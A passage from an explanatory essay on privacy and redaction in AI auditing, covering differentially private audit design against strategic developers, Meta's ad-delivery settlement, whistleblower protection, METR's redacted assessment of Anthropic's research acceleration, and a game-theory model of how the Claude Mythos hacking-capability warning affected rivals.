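Differential privacy also requires more noise in rates measured on small groups. An audit of a hiring model might report how often it wrongly rejects applicants from each ethnic group. At ε = 1, a rate measured on 50,000 applicants needs noise with a scale of 0.002 percentage points, while a rate measured on 200 needs noise with a scale of 0.5 percentage points. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* warn that noise can create or amplify bias because it affects small groups more. A developer can also tell from the noise levels which groups an auditor will find hardest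 to monitor.

### The auditor moves first

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies what happens when a developer takes advantage of this. It models the audit as a three-step game.

1. The auditor announces how it will divide two limited resources among several harms. One is follow-up effort, such as investigations. The other is the total privacy budget, and a harm that receives more of it gets a less noisy statistic.
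2. The developer sees this allocation and decides how much effort to spend on reducing each harm.
3. A trusted service publishes a noisy statistic for every harm, and the auditor follows up as announced.

For harm j, let f_j be its share of the follow-up effort and q_j the informativeness of its statistic, which runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no noise. Their product, f_j q_j, is the harm's observation score. Both factors matter, because a precise statistic achieves little if nobody acts on it. Let r_j be the harm that remains after the developer's efforts. The developer minimises

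(f₁q₁r₁ + f₂q₂r₂ + …) + cost of its efforts,

so it cares about a harm only as far as the audit exposes it. The auditor also gives each harm a weight w_j for its importance to society, and tries to minimise the observability gap,

G = w₁(1 − f₁q₁)r₁ + w₂(1 − f₂q₂)r₂ + …

A harm adds most to the gap when it is important, large and poorly observed. G is a way to compare one allocation with another. It does not measure the expected amount of undetected harm, because the observation score is not a probability of detection.

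### Three harms and two allocations

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, three harms each start at 1. The first has weight 3, and the other two have weight 1 each. The total privacy budget is 3, and a budget of ε_j gives informativeness 1 − e^(−ε_j). An effort of m reduces a harm to e^(−m) and lowers the developer's payoff by m²/2.

The table compares an equal allocation with a welfare-aware one, which favours the most important harm. Each row follows from the ones above it.

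| Step | Equal, each harm | Welfare-aware, harm 1 | Welfare-aware, harms 2 and 3 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up share, f | 0.333 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Privacy budget, ε | 1 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Informativeness, q | 0.632 | 0.909 | 0.259 |
| Observation score, f × q | 0.211 | 0.546 | 0.052 |
| Developer's effort, m | 0.177 | 0.375 | 0.049 |
| Remaining harm, r | 0.838 | 0.687 | 0.952 |
| (1 − f × q) × r | 0.6615 | 0.3123 | 0.9025 |

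The developer adds effort, m, until the burden of a little more equals the resulting reduction in exposure, which happens when m = f × q × e^(−m). With a score of 0.211, m is 0.177. Under the welfare-aware allocation, the developer more than doubles its effort on the first harm and puts almost none into the other two.

The gap is the weighted sum of the last row. Under the equal allocation it is 5 × 0.6615, or 3.308. Under the welfare-aware allocation it is 3 × 0.3123 + 2 × 0.9025, or 2.742, which is 17 per cent lower.

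All of that reduction comes from observing the important harm better. If the developer had kept its effort at 0.177 on every harm, the welfare-aware gap would have been 2.732, slightly lower than with adaptation. The developer's response reduces the weighted total of remaining harm from 4.191 to 3.966. But the unweighted total rises from 2.51 to 2.59, and people exposed to the second and third harms are worse off than under the equal allocation. Whether the welfare-aware allocation is an improvement therefore depends on whether the auditor has chosen the right weights.

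### When adaptation widens the gap

Burnat and Davidson prove that adaptation makes matters worse in a symmetric case with two harms. The harms start at the same size, effort works and costs as in the example above, and the developer spends its whole budget. The auditor observes harm 1 better than harm 2. If

w₂(1 − f₂q₂) ≥ w₁(1 − f₁q₁),

a developer that responds to the allocation leaves a larger gap than one that divides its effort equally.

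Suppose both harms start at 10 and have a weight of 1, their observation scores are 0.5 and 0.2, and the developer has the resources for an effort of 1 on each. Equal effort leaves 3.68 of each harm, and the gap is 4.78. A developer that adapts puts an effort of 1.20 into the first harm and 0.75 into the second, leaving 3.02 and 4.72. Total harm rises from 7.36 to 7.74, because each extra unit of effort on the first harm takes more resources and removes less harm. The gap rises to 5.29, because more of the remaining harm is now of the second kind, which the auditor observes less well.

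When the first harm has a weight of 3, the condition no longer holds. Adaptation then lowers the gap from 8.46 to 8.30, because the developer moves its effort to the harm that matters most. Uneven observation is therefore not always bad. Burnat and Davidson narrowed their theorem after finding a counterexample to an earlier version.

They also show that an auditor should not always allocate resources in proportion to harm. In their counterexample, two harms have the same size and weight, but noise obscures the second more. With privacy budgets ε₁ and ε₂, the statistics for the two harms have informativeness 1 − e^(−2ε₁) and 1 − e^(−ε₂). Allocating by harm would give each a budget of 1, for an informativeness of 0.865 and 0.632. The first statistic is then already so precise that a little more budget improves the second one faster. The gain in this example is small, since moving 0.15 of the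 budget to the second harm reduces the gap from 0.948 to 0.943, about half a per cent.

### Searching for a better allocation

No simple formula gives the best allocation in general, so Burnat and Davidson propose an algorithm, Strategic Private Audit Design (SPAD). It starts with any allocation and calculates the developer's best response. It then estimates how the gap would change if each harm received slightly more follow-up or privacy budget and the developer responded again. It adjusts the allocation to reduce the gap and repeats these steps until further changes make little difference. The final allocation can be better than similar allocations but not the best overall, so Burnat and Davidson ran SPAD from five random starting points.

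In tests on artificial data with 50 random seeds, all the methods performed similarly at the smallest privacy budget. At larger budgets, SPAD reduced the gap by 5 to 14 per cent compared with an equal allocation when all the harms had the same weight, and by 20 to 44 per cent when the weights differed. An auditor could get part of that benefit just by dividing its resources in proportion to the weights. SPAD's advantage over that simpler rule was 13 to 20 per cent.

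These figures also assume that the auditor knows how much it costs the developer to reduce each harm and how well its efforts work. A regulator would rarely know this. Burnat and Davidson also calculate each statistic's informativeness at one reference level of harm, which in their simulations differed substantially from the level that remained. But a large harm is easier to detect through the same noise than a small one. A developer that neglected a poorly observed harm would make it more visible, so the model may exaggerate the incentive to neglect it.

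The result also depends on the developer knowing the allocation. If the auditor in the three-harm example kept its allocation secret and the developer assumed equal treatment, the gap would be 2.732 instead of 2.742, but the weighted total harm would stay at 4.191 instead of falling to 3.966. Announcing the allocation lets the auditor influence where the developer directs its effort. The allocation would also be hard to keep secret over repeated audits, because readers need to know the noise level to interpret the statistics, and the developer would see which findings led to investigations.

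No auditor yet uses this method on an AI developer. Burnat and Davidson treat differentially private audits of AI harms as a design problem for future audits, and nobody has tested whether real developers respond as their model predicts.

### Noise in Meta's housing-ad audits

The nearest real case is Meta's 2022 settlement of a US Department of Justice lawsuit, which alleged that Meta's system discriminated in choosing who saw housing ads. Meta agreed that, for a set share of ads, the mix of sexes and estimated races among people who saw the ad would be close to the mix among people eligible to see it. It added differential privacy noise to its estimates of race. According to Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight*, a court was to oversee the system until June 2026.

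Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), a report by the consulting firm that checked Meta's compliance, used artificial data to measure the effect of the noise. Without noise, 54.2 per cent of ads were within five percentage points of the eligible mix, compared with an average of 32.9 per cent with noise. For one ad, 30 runs on the same data gave differences ranging from 2.9 to 26.3 points. Noise tends to increase the measured difference because a difference can't be less than zero. If the two mixes are identical, any error makes them look further apart.

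Here the noise made Meta look worse, and the company still met its targets. But Meta added the noise itself. Burnat and Davidson rule this out in their game by having a trusted service run the audit. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had not told the auditor the value of ε. A company in that position could get more ads to pass by adding less noise, without changing who sees the ads. It could also blame noise for any discrepancy that outside researchers found.

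The settlement also shows how a company can adapt to what an audit measures. The settlement's audit counted how many times Meta showed an ad, not how many people saw it, so Meta could improve its result by showing an ad repeatedly to the same people. It also weighted all ads above a minimum size equally, so Meta could meet the target by correcting mainly small advertisers' ads. Imana and colleagues do not show that Meta did either. When they ran pairs of identical ads, Meta's correction reduced the difference between the two mixes but raised the cost per person reached, so a given budget reached fewer people.

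### When privacy weakens the motive to manipulate

An older line of research treats privacy as a defence against manipulation. In mechanism design, economists look for rules that give self-interested participants good reason to report honestly. McSherry and Talwar (2007) pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that no participant can much change the outcome of a differentially private rule, so each has little to gain by lying.

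If a participant's benefit from the outcome lies between 0 and 1, lying can change its expected benefit by at most a factor of e^ε, so it can gain at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.05 when ε is 0.05. Pai and Roth (2013) note in *Privacy and Mechanism Design* that the protection extends to groups that lie together, although it weakens as they grow. For ten participants at ε = 0.05, the factor is e^0.5, which allows a gain of up to 65 per cent.

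But limiting what a participant can gain by lying also limits what it can lose. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, a 2010 paper by Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, gives an example in which a seller uses a differentially private rule to choose a price from buyers' stated valuations. Each buyer values the product at 1 but does best by saying 0.5, which lowers the price slightly. When they all do this, the seller's revenue falls by half. Pai and Roth describe making reports binding as one remedy. A buyer who overstates the product's value may then have to pay more than it is worth to them.

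*Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (2011) notes that the argument also requires a limit on how much a participant can gain. If first place on a leaderboard is worth a billion dollars to a developer, 5 per cent of that is still a strong motive.

This reasoning gives little protection in an AI audit because it applies only to the party whose record the noise covers. In Burnat and Davidson's game, the noise protects people in the audit data, while the developer can change how its system treats all of them. An auditor could limit the developer's own influence only by adding enough noise to hide all of the developer's results. For an average of six developers' scores at ε = 0.05, the noise would need a scale of 333 points, though the scores span only 100.

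### Hiding who reported a problem

An auditor can reveal information by choosing whom to investigate, even before it publishes anything. If an employee reports a danger in confidence and an audit soon follows, the company may guess who spoke. European law requires confidential reporting channels but does not limit what a company can infer from the audit. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) applies differential privacy to the choice of whom to investigate.

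In the model, an auditor repeatedly picks one target from a list, which may include whole companies, teams or products. Ideally, it would pick the target with the most reports since its last audit. The company sees every choice, knows the auditor's method and may know about every report except one. The method guarantees that adding or removing that report changes the probability of any set of audit decisions by at most δ. The company's chance of guessing correctly whether someone filed the report then rises by at most δ/2. At δ = 0.1, a 50 per cent chance could rise to 55 per cent.

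Always auditing the most-reported target gives no useful protection, because a single report is certain to trigger an audit if there are no others. The auditor could instead pick a target at random with probability p and otherwise pick the most-reported one. With C targets, a first report then raises its target's chance of an audit from 1/C to (1 − p) + p/C. This increase, (1 − p)(1 − 1/C), must not exceed δ. For 50 targets and δ = 0.1, the auditor has to pick at random at least 90 per cent of the time. It therefore picks the most-reported target at most 12 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent by chance. A target that leads with 500 reports is no more likely to be audited than one that leads with a single report.

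Richter and Kusner instead add noise to each target's running count of reports and audit the target with the highest noisy count. The noise can hide one report but not a large lead. It grows very slowly, in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of audits. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 audits, the noise on a count has a standard deviation of up to about 13 reports. If one of 50 targets led all the others by 64 reports, the auditor would miss it only about 1 per cent of the time. In simulations of 1,000 audits, the method performed almost as well as always choosing the most-reported target.

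The method works best with many reports, but a frontier AI company may produce only a few. The noise would usually hide a lead of three reports. No other method with the same guarantee can avoid this problem, because the guarantee limits how much one report can change a company's chance of an audit. With six companies, no other reports and δ = 0.1, a single warning could raise its target's chance from about 17 per cent to at most 27 per cent. The method also gives every report the same weight, however serious it is. An auditor could act at once on an urgent warning, but the person who sent it would lose the privacy protection.

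Someone who files three reports gets a privacy guarantee only a third as strong, and everyone has to trust the auditor to keep the real counts secret. Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits. They also warn that the method does not protect against leaked access logs or an audit with too narrow a scope. For example, if the auditors ask about one safety test that three people ran, the company will know to suspect those three.

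## METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

An evaluator can also protect a company's secrets by redacting evidence from a published report while leaving in its conclusions. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published a redacted assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. If AI models help build their successors, each generation may take less time to develop than the last, leaving outsiders less time to assess it. Competitors can use the assessment's findings to judge how fast Anthropic is progressing, and they might learn from the underlying evidence how to keep up.

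### Eleven weeks of access

METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training metrics, the amount of computing used, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model.

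METR worked from Anthropic's records. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Anthropic also told METR when each model became available to most employees, so METR could place models the public never saw on the same timeline as released ones.

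Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the reasons for this arrangement. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

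### About twice the earlier pace

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. METR added that it would not be surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main evidence METR could publish was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in about one year.

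That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look faster than it was.

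Mowshowitz notes that adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A reader who saw only the public models could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump and then returned to its old pace.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. If that share applies to the extra speed, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR gave these estimates little weight. An engineer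 who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run.

### What Anthropic could remove

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with the redaction terms. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed information. METR shared its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

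The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. METR says this table and notes elsewhere in the text describe every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although some were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Readers can therefore see which parts of the argument depend on redacted evidence, but they can't check those parts. For example, one of the main conclusions Mowshowitz lists is that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

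METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". That reliance matters more than it would if the evidence were clear, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Another expert with the same material might have settled on 1.5 or 2.5.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued for a different standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra (2026) wrote that readers should have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but as far as possible should not have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders recognise a weak evaluator and makes it harder for a company to choose a friendly one. Cotra accepted that the need to protect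 intellectual property would make full transparency impossible.

Readers had lost less to redaction in METR's earlier reports. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said the removals did not affect the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Those companies could likewise approve which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control, according to a METR thread that backlist reposted as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

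The difference probably arises because an evaluator can often show that a model is dangerous without explaining how the developer built it, but to explain why a company's research has become faster, it has to discuss the company's methods, which competitors most want to know about.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A company can also withhold detail by reporting only which side of a threshold a result falls on. Anthropic did this in the public text of its August 2026 risk report, where it acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The report was published on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less conviction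 than before because its best task-based tests had become saturated.

METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

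The public sentence accurately described Anthropic's central estimate, but it could still mislead, because a speed-up of 1.1 is also below two. A reader who thought every value between 1 and 2 equally likely would guess 1.5 and expect Anthropic to need eight months for work that used to take a year, whereas at 1.97 it needs just over six.

Readers also couldn't tell from the sentence how uncertain Anthropic was. If the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3 and was as likely to be too high as too low, the chance that the true speed-up exceeded two would be about 46 per cent. Anthropic believed its estimate was on the high side, which would reduce this chance, but few readers of the public text would have guessed that the question was so close.

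Organisers using the Ladder also publish rounded results, but they avoid misleading readers in this way by choosing the step in advance and rounding to the nearest multiple. With a step of 0.5, they would have published 1.97 as 2.0, and rounding could never shift a result by more than 0.25. A company that chooses its wording after seeing the result can, deliberately or not, pick a threshold just above it.

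The choice of wording matters because safety policies attach duties to thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. Investors and rivals learned that Anthropic had met the threshold, but could not tell from the announcement how fast it was already progressing.

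### OpenAI publishes its loss record

OpenAI released a more direct measure of its progress on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the history of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. This loss works like the log-loss in some Kaggle competitions. If it falls from 0.70 to 0.60, the typical probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text rises from about 50 to 55 per cent.

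In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from this record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Under standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing used in training, the fall should have slowed. Nobody has established how to convert the figure of seven, which describes how well models predict text, into the figure of 1.9, which describes benchmark results, so comparing them does not show that OpenAI was accelerating more than Anthropic.

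Anyone can repeat METR's calculation or fit a different curve to the same points, but nobody can do this for the redacted part of the Anthropic assessment. However, OpenAI chose what to release and readers have to trust its measurements, whereas METR was able to question Anthropic's staff about Anthropic's measurements.

OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which also limited what rivals could infer. Competitors presumably don't have that code, so they can't test their own models on it to work out how far ahead OpenAI is, though they can see how quickly OpenAI has improved. Other companies could use the same approach to publish their rate of improvement without revealing their exact position relative to competitors.

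### Legal and professional rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models. A developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A statement about research speed relates to that risk only indirectly, so developers can probably still choose which threshold to report.

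Under the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories give the EU's AI Office unredacted safety reports on their most capable models, unless national security law requires redactions. The public may receive only a summary, from which the company can remove sensitive commercial information.

SB 53 covers documents that developers publish to comply with it, and the code covers developers' reports on their own models, so neither sets terms for a report like METR's. METR's redaction terms came from its arrangement with Anthropic.

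In a post published by the international network of government evaluators to which Canada belongs, ISED recommends maximum transparency by default and lists three kinds of material that an evaluator may need to withhold: dangerous data, attack techniques and test questions that could leak into training. The list does not include commercial secrets, but the advice is mainly about designing tests, so ISED may not have considered evaluators working inside a company. ISED also asks evaluators to describe in general terms anything they withhold, much as METR did in its table.

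ISED would also let trusted bodies see more than the public, and a committee of the British Parliament has sought such access from Anthropic. Its chair, Liam Byrne, requested the unredacted assessment on 27 November, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the withheld material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify and described this as a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

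The committee replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026) argued in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that a good reason to keep material from the public does not rule out showing it to Parliament in confidence. If Anthropic's only concern is that competitors might read the material, a confidential copy would address most of it. A leak would still be possible, and the risk grows with every additional reader. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March, and in May they tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that they obtained no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses.

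### No limit on what a reader can infer

Under differential privacy at ε = 1, a release can multiply a reader's odds about one record by at most 2.72, but redaction sets no such limit. Suppose a rival thought the odds were 1 to 4 that AI had raised Anthropic's research speed by more than half. After reading METR's assessment, the rival might put them at 4 to 1. That sixteenfold change, equivalent to an ε of about 2.8, would come entirely from a conclusion that Anthropic allowed METR to publish.

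Readers may also be able to work out redacted facts from what remains, for example when a report gives a total and all but one of its parts. Later publications can also fill gaps. Anthropic had reported only "not yet by a factor of 2", and three months later METR published the figure of 1.97. Someone deciding what to redact therefore has to guess what readers already know and what they will learn later. A differential privacy guarantee holds whatever else readers know, but it could not have replaced redaction here, because it protects individual records and the secret was a whole company's results.

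A redacted report can also be biased, because a company with a stake in the findings chooses what to remove. Laplace noise is as likely to raise a figure as to lower it, but a company could, even without meaning to, remove mostly the evidence that makes it look worse. METR's terms offered some protection, since METR based its conclusions on everything it had seen and could say which ones depended on redacted material. Anthropic could therefore weaken the published argument for a conclusion but could not reverse it.

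This protection does not cover evidence that a company leaves out of its own report. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. The report also depended heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR states in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Such omissions are harder to notice than redactions because the text does not mark them.

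### What redaction let the public learn

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions while conceding that they made METR's work harder to check. His reasons were that the removed material was commercially sensitive and that rivals might use it to speed up their own research. If they could, publishing it might have worsened the danger that METR was studying. But a company would remove the same passages whether it was protecting the public from an AI race or protecting its own lead. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

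The better argument for redaction is that the public learned things it probably would not have learned otherwise. Anthropic had a right to redact but still let METR publish scores for unreleased models, the estimate of 1.9 and the figure of 1.97 that METR calculated from the private August report. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer cuts but accepts them in exchange for the assessment. He also urges Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

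The August report supports the same argument. In it, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against biological weapons and the existence of an internal model that it does not plan to release. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company did not have to reveal much of this. A company may be more willing to report its mistakes if it can keep its methods secret.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much access Anthropic would have granted without the right to redact. It might have refused METR access, or it might have accepted narrower cuts, such as removing the details of a training method but leaving in the measured effect. METR could test this in its next assessment by asking Anthropic to justify each redaction and publishing how many METR contested.

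## The Claude Mythos Preview warning and its effect on rivals

A developer that warns its model is dangerous can reveal how advanced it is, even if it redacts its methods. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. The warning gave defenders a reason to start repairing the flaws, but competitors could also infer from it that Anthropic had pulled ahead. In November 2026, Haotian Ding, of Renmin University of China's School of Finance, used game theory to study when such a warning makes a rival speed up and whether it still leaves the public safer.

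### What Anthropic disclosed and withheld

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic did not plan a general release. It gave roughly 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model to search for flaws in important software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

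Anthropic withheld the details of flaws that software maintainers had not fully fixed, which were more than 99 per cent of those Mythos Preview had found (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). For some of these flaws, it published hashes of documents that it promised to release within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Anyone could then check that Anthropic already had the documents in April. The organisers of the proposed LLM Olympiad would publish hashes of their problems in the same way. Until the documents were released, readers had to rely mostly on reviewers Anthropic had hired, who gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of the 198 reports they checked.

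Anthropic was much more open about the model's capabilities. In one test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model produced two in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they had not trained the model specifically for this work, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. A rival could conclude that it needed no special method, and that its own next general-purpose model might develop the same ability.

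### How competitors responded

OpenAI caught up quickly, releasing GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten runs. Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had estimated that other companies would need six to 18 months to catch up, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their head start faster than expected.

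But OpenAI had started work on its own model well before the warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* describes a memo in which Altman told staff that OpenAI had finished pretraining, the main stage of training, for the model that became GPT-5.5. Natural 20's *OpenAI Is Betting Everything on One Model* dates the memo to 24 March. Two days later, Fortune (2026) revealed the existence of Mythos after seeing documents Anthropic had left in a publicly accessible data store. On the day of the official announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model.

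The warning therefore cannot explain why OpenAI built GPT-5.5, though it may have affected the last weeks of work or the release date. According to The Decoder, the UK institute regards strong hacking skills as a by-product of general progress, so two companies at a similar level could develop them at about the same time without influencing each other.

OpenAI also responded by helping defenders. On 14 April it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions for vetted security specialists. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that an access programme begun in February was expanding to thousands of individuals. These steps don't necessarily mean that OpenAI was developing new capabilities faster. In August, Semafor's *China's AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) noted reports that ByteDance was developing a rival to Mythos, but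 that doesn't show whether the warning prompted the project.

A different episode is better evidence that developers react to news of a competitor's progress. Ding recounts that OpenAI said it had begun a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That news was about mathematics and included no warning of danger that might have made a rival more cautious.

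The benefit to defenders is easier to document. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations with access had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. They found these flaws by using the model, and Anthropic could have given them access without a public announcement.

### A laboratory, a rival and a proven hazard

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that has proof of a hazard and must decide whether to warn the public. The laboratory knows whether it is advanced, meaning that it has reached a milestone where a rival could still catch up. A warning proves the hazard but does not reveal whether the laboratory is advanced. After seeing whether there is a warning, the rival either keeps to its research schedule or accelerates. The model uses these quantities:

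- q is the probability that a laboratory with proof of a hazard is advanced.
- b is the laboratory's benefit from warning, which includes the value of the defenders' response and any outside reward.
- k is its cost of preparing the warning, such as checking the evidence and removing sensitive details. It is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and C.
- K_H is what an advanced laboratory loses if the rival accelerates, and K_L is the smaller loss for one that is not advanced.
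- x is the probability that the rival accelerates after a warning.
- u is how likely the rival must think it is that the laboratory is advanced before accelerating pays.

The value of u depends on the rival's gains and costs. If accelerating is worth v_H against an advanced laboratory and v_L against any other, costs c, and carries an extra risk cost h once the hazard is proven, then

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

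With v_H = 10, v_L = 0, c = 3 and h = 1, the rival breaks even when it thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the laboratory is advanced. Ding assumes that without a warning the rival would keep to its schedule.

A laboratory warns if its benefit covers both the cost k and the expected loss from acceleration. An advanced one therefore warns when k is at most b − K_H x. Since k is spread evenly between 0 and C, the shares of laboratories that warn are

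z_H = (b − K_H x)/C for advanced ones and z_L = (b − K_L x)/C for the others.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a laboratory that has warned is advanced are

[q/(1 − q)] × (b − K_H x)/(b − K_L x).

Suppose that q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1, C = 5 and b = 2. If the rival never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. After a warning, the rival would then put the chance that the laboratory was advanced at 60 per cent, which is enough to make acceleration worthwhile. If the rival always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would gain 2 from warning but lose 2 to the rival and a further k, so it would stay silent. Only a laboratory that was not advanced would then warn, so the rival would have no reason to accelerate.

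The equilibrium lies between these extremes, at the value of x that keeps the rival's belief at exactly 40 per cent. The rival is then indifferent, so it can accelerate after some warnings and not others. Setting the odds equal to 0.4/0.6 gives

1.5 × (b − 2x)/(b − x) = 2/3, so x = b/2.8.

The rival accelerates after 36 per cent of warnings when b = 1 and after 71 per cent when b = 2. In general, if q is greater than u, x equals b divided by

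K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L)/(q − u),

up to a maximum of 1. If q is no greater than u, warnings never cause acceleration.

When b is no larger than K_L, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because the rival would treat any warning as proof that the laboratory is advanced. Ding argues that this equilibrium is fragile because a laboratory that isn't advanced has more to gain from warning, so the rival should suspect that an unexpected warning came from such a laboratory.

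### Silence, subsidies and confidential reports

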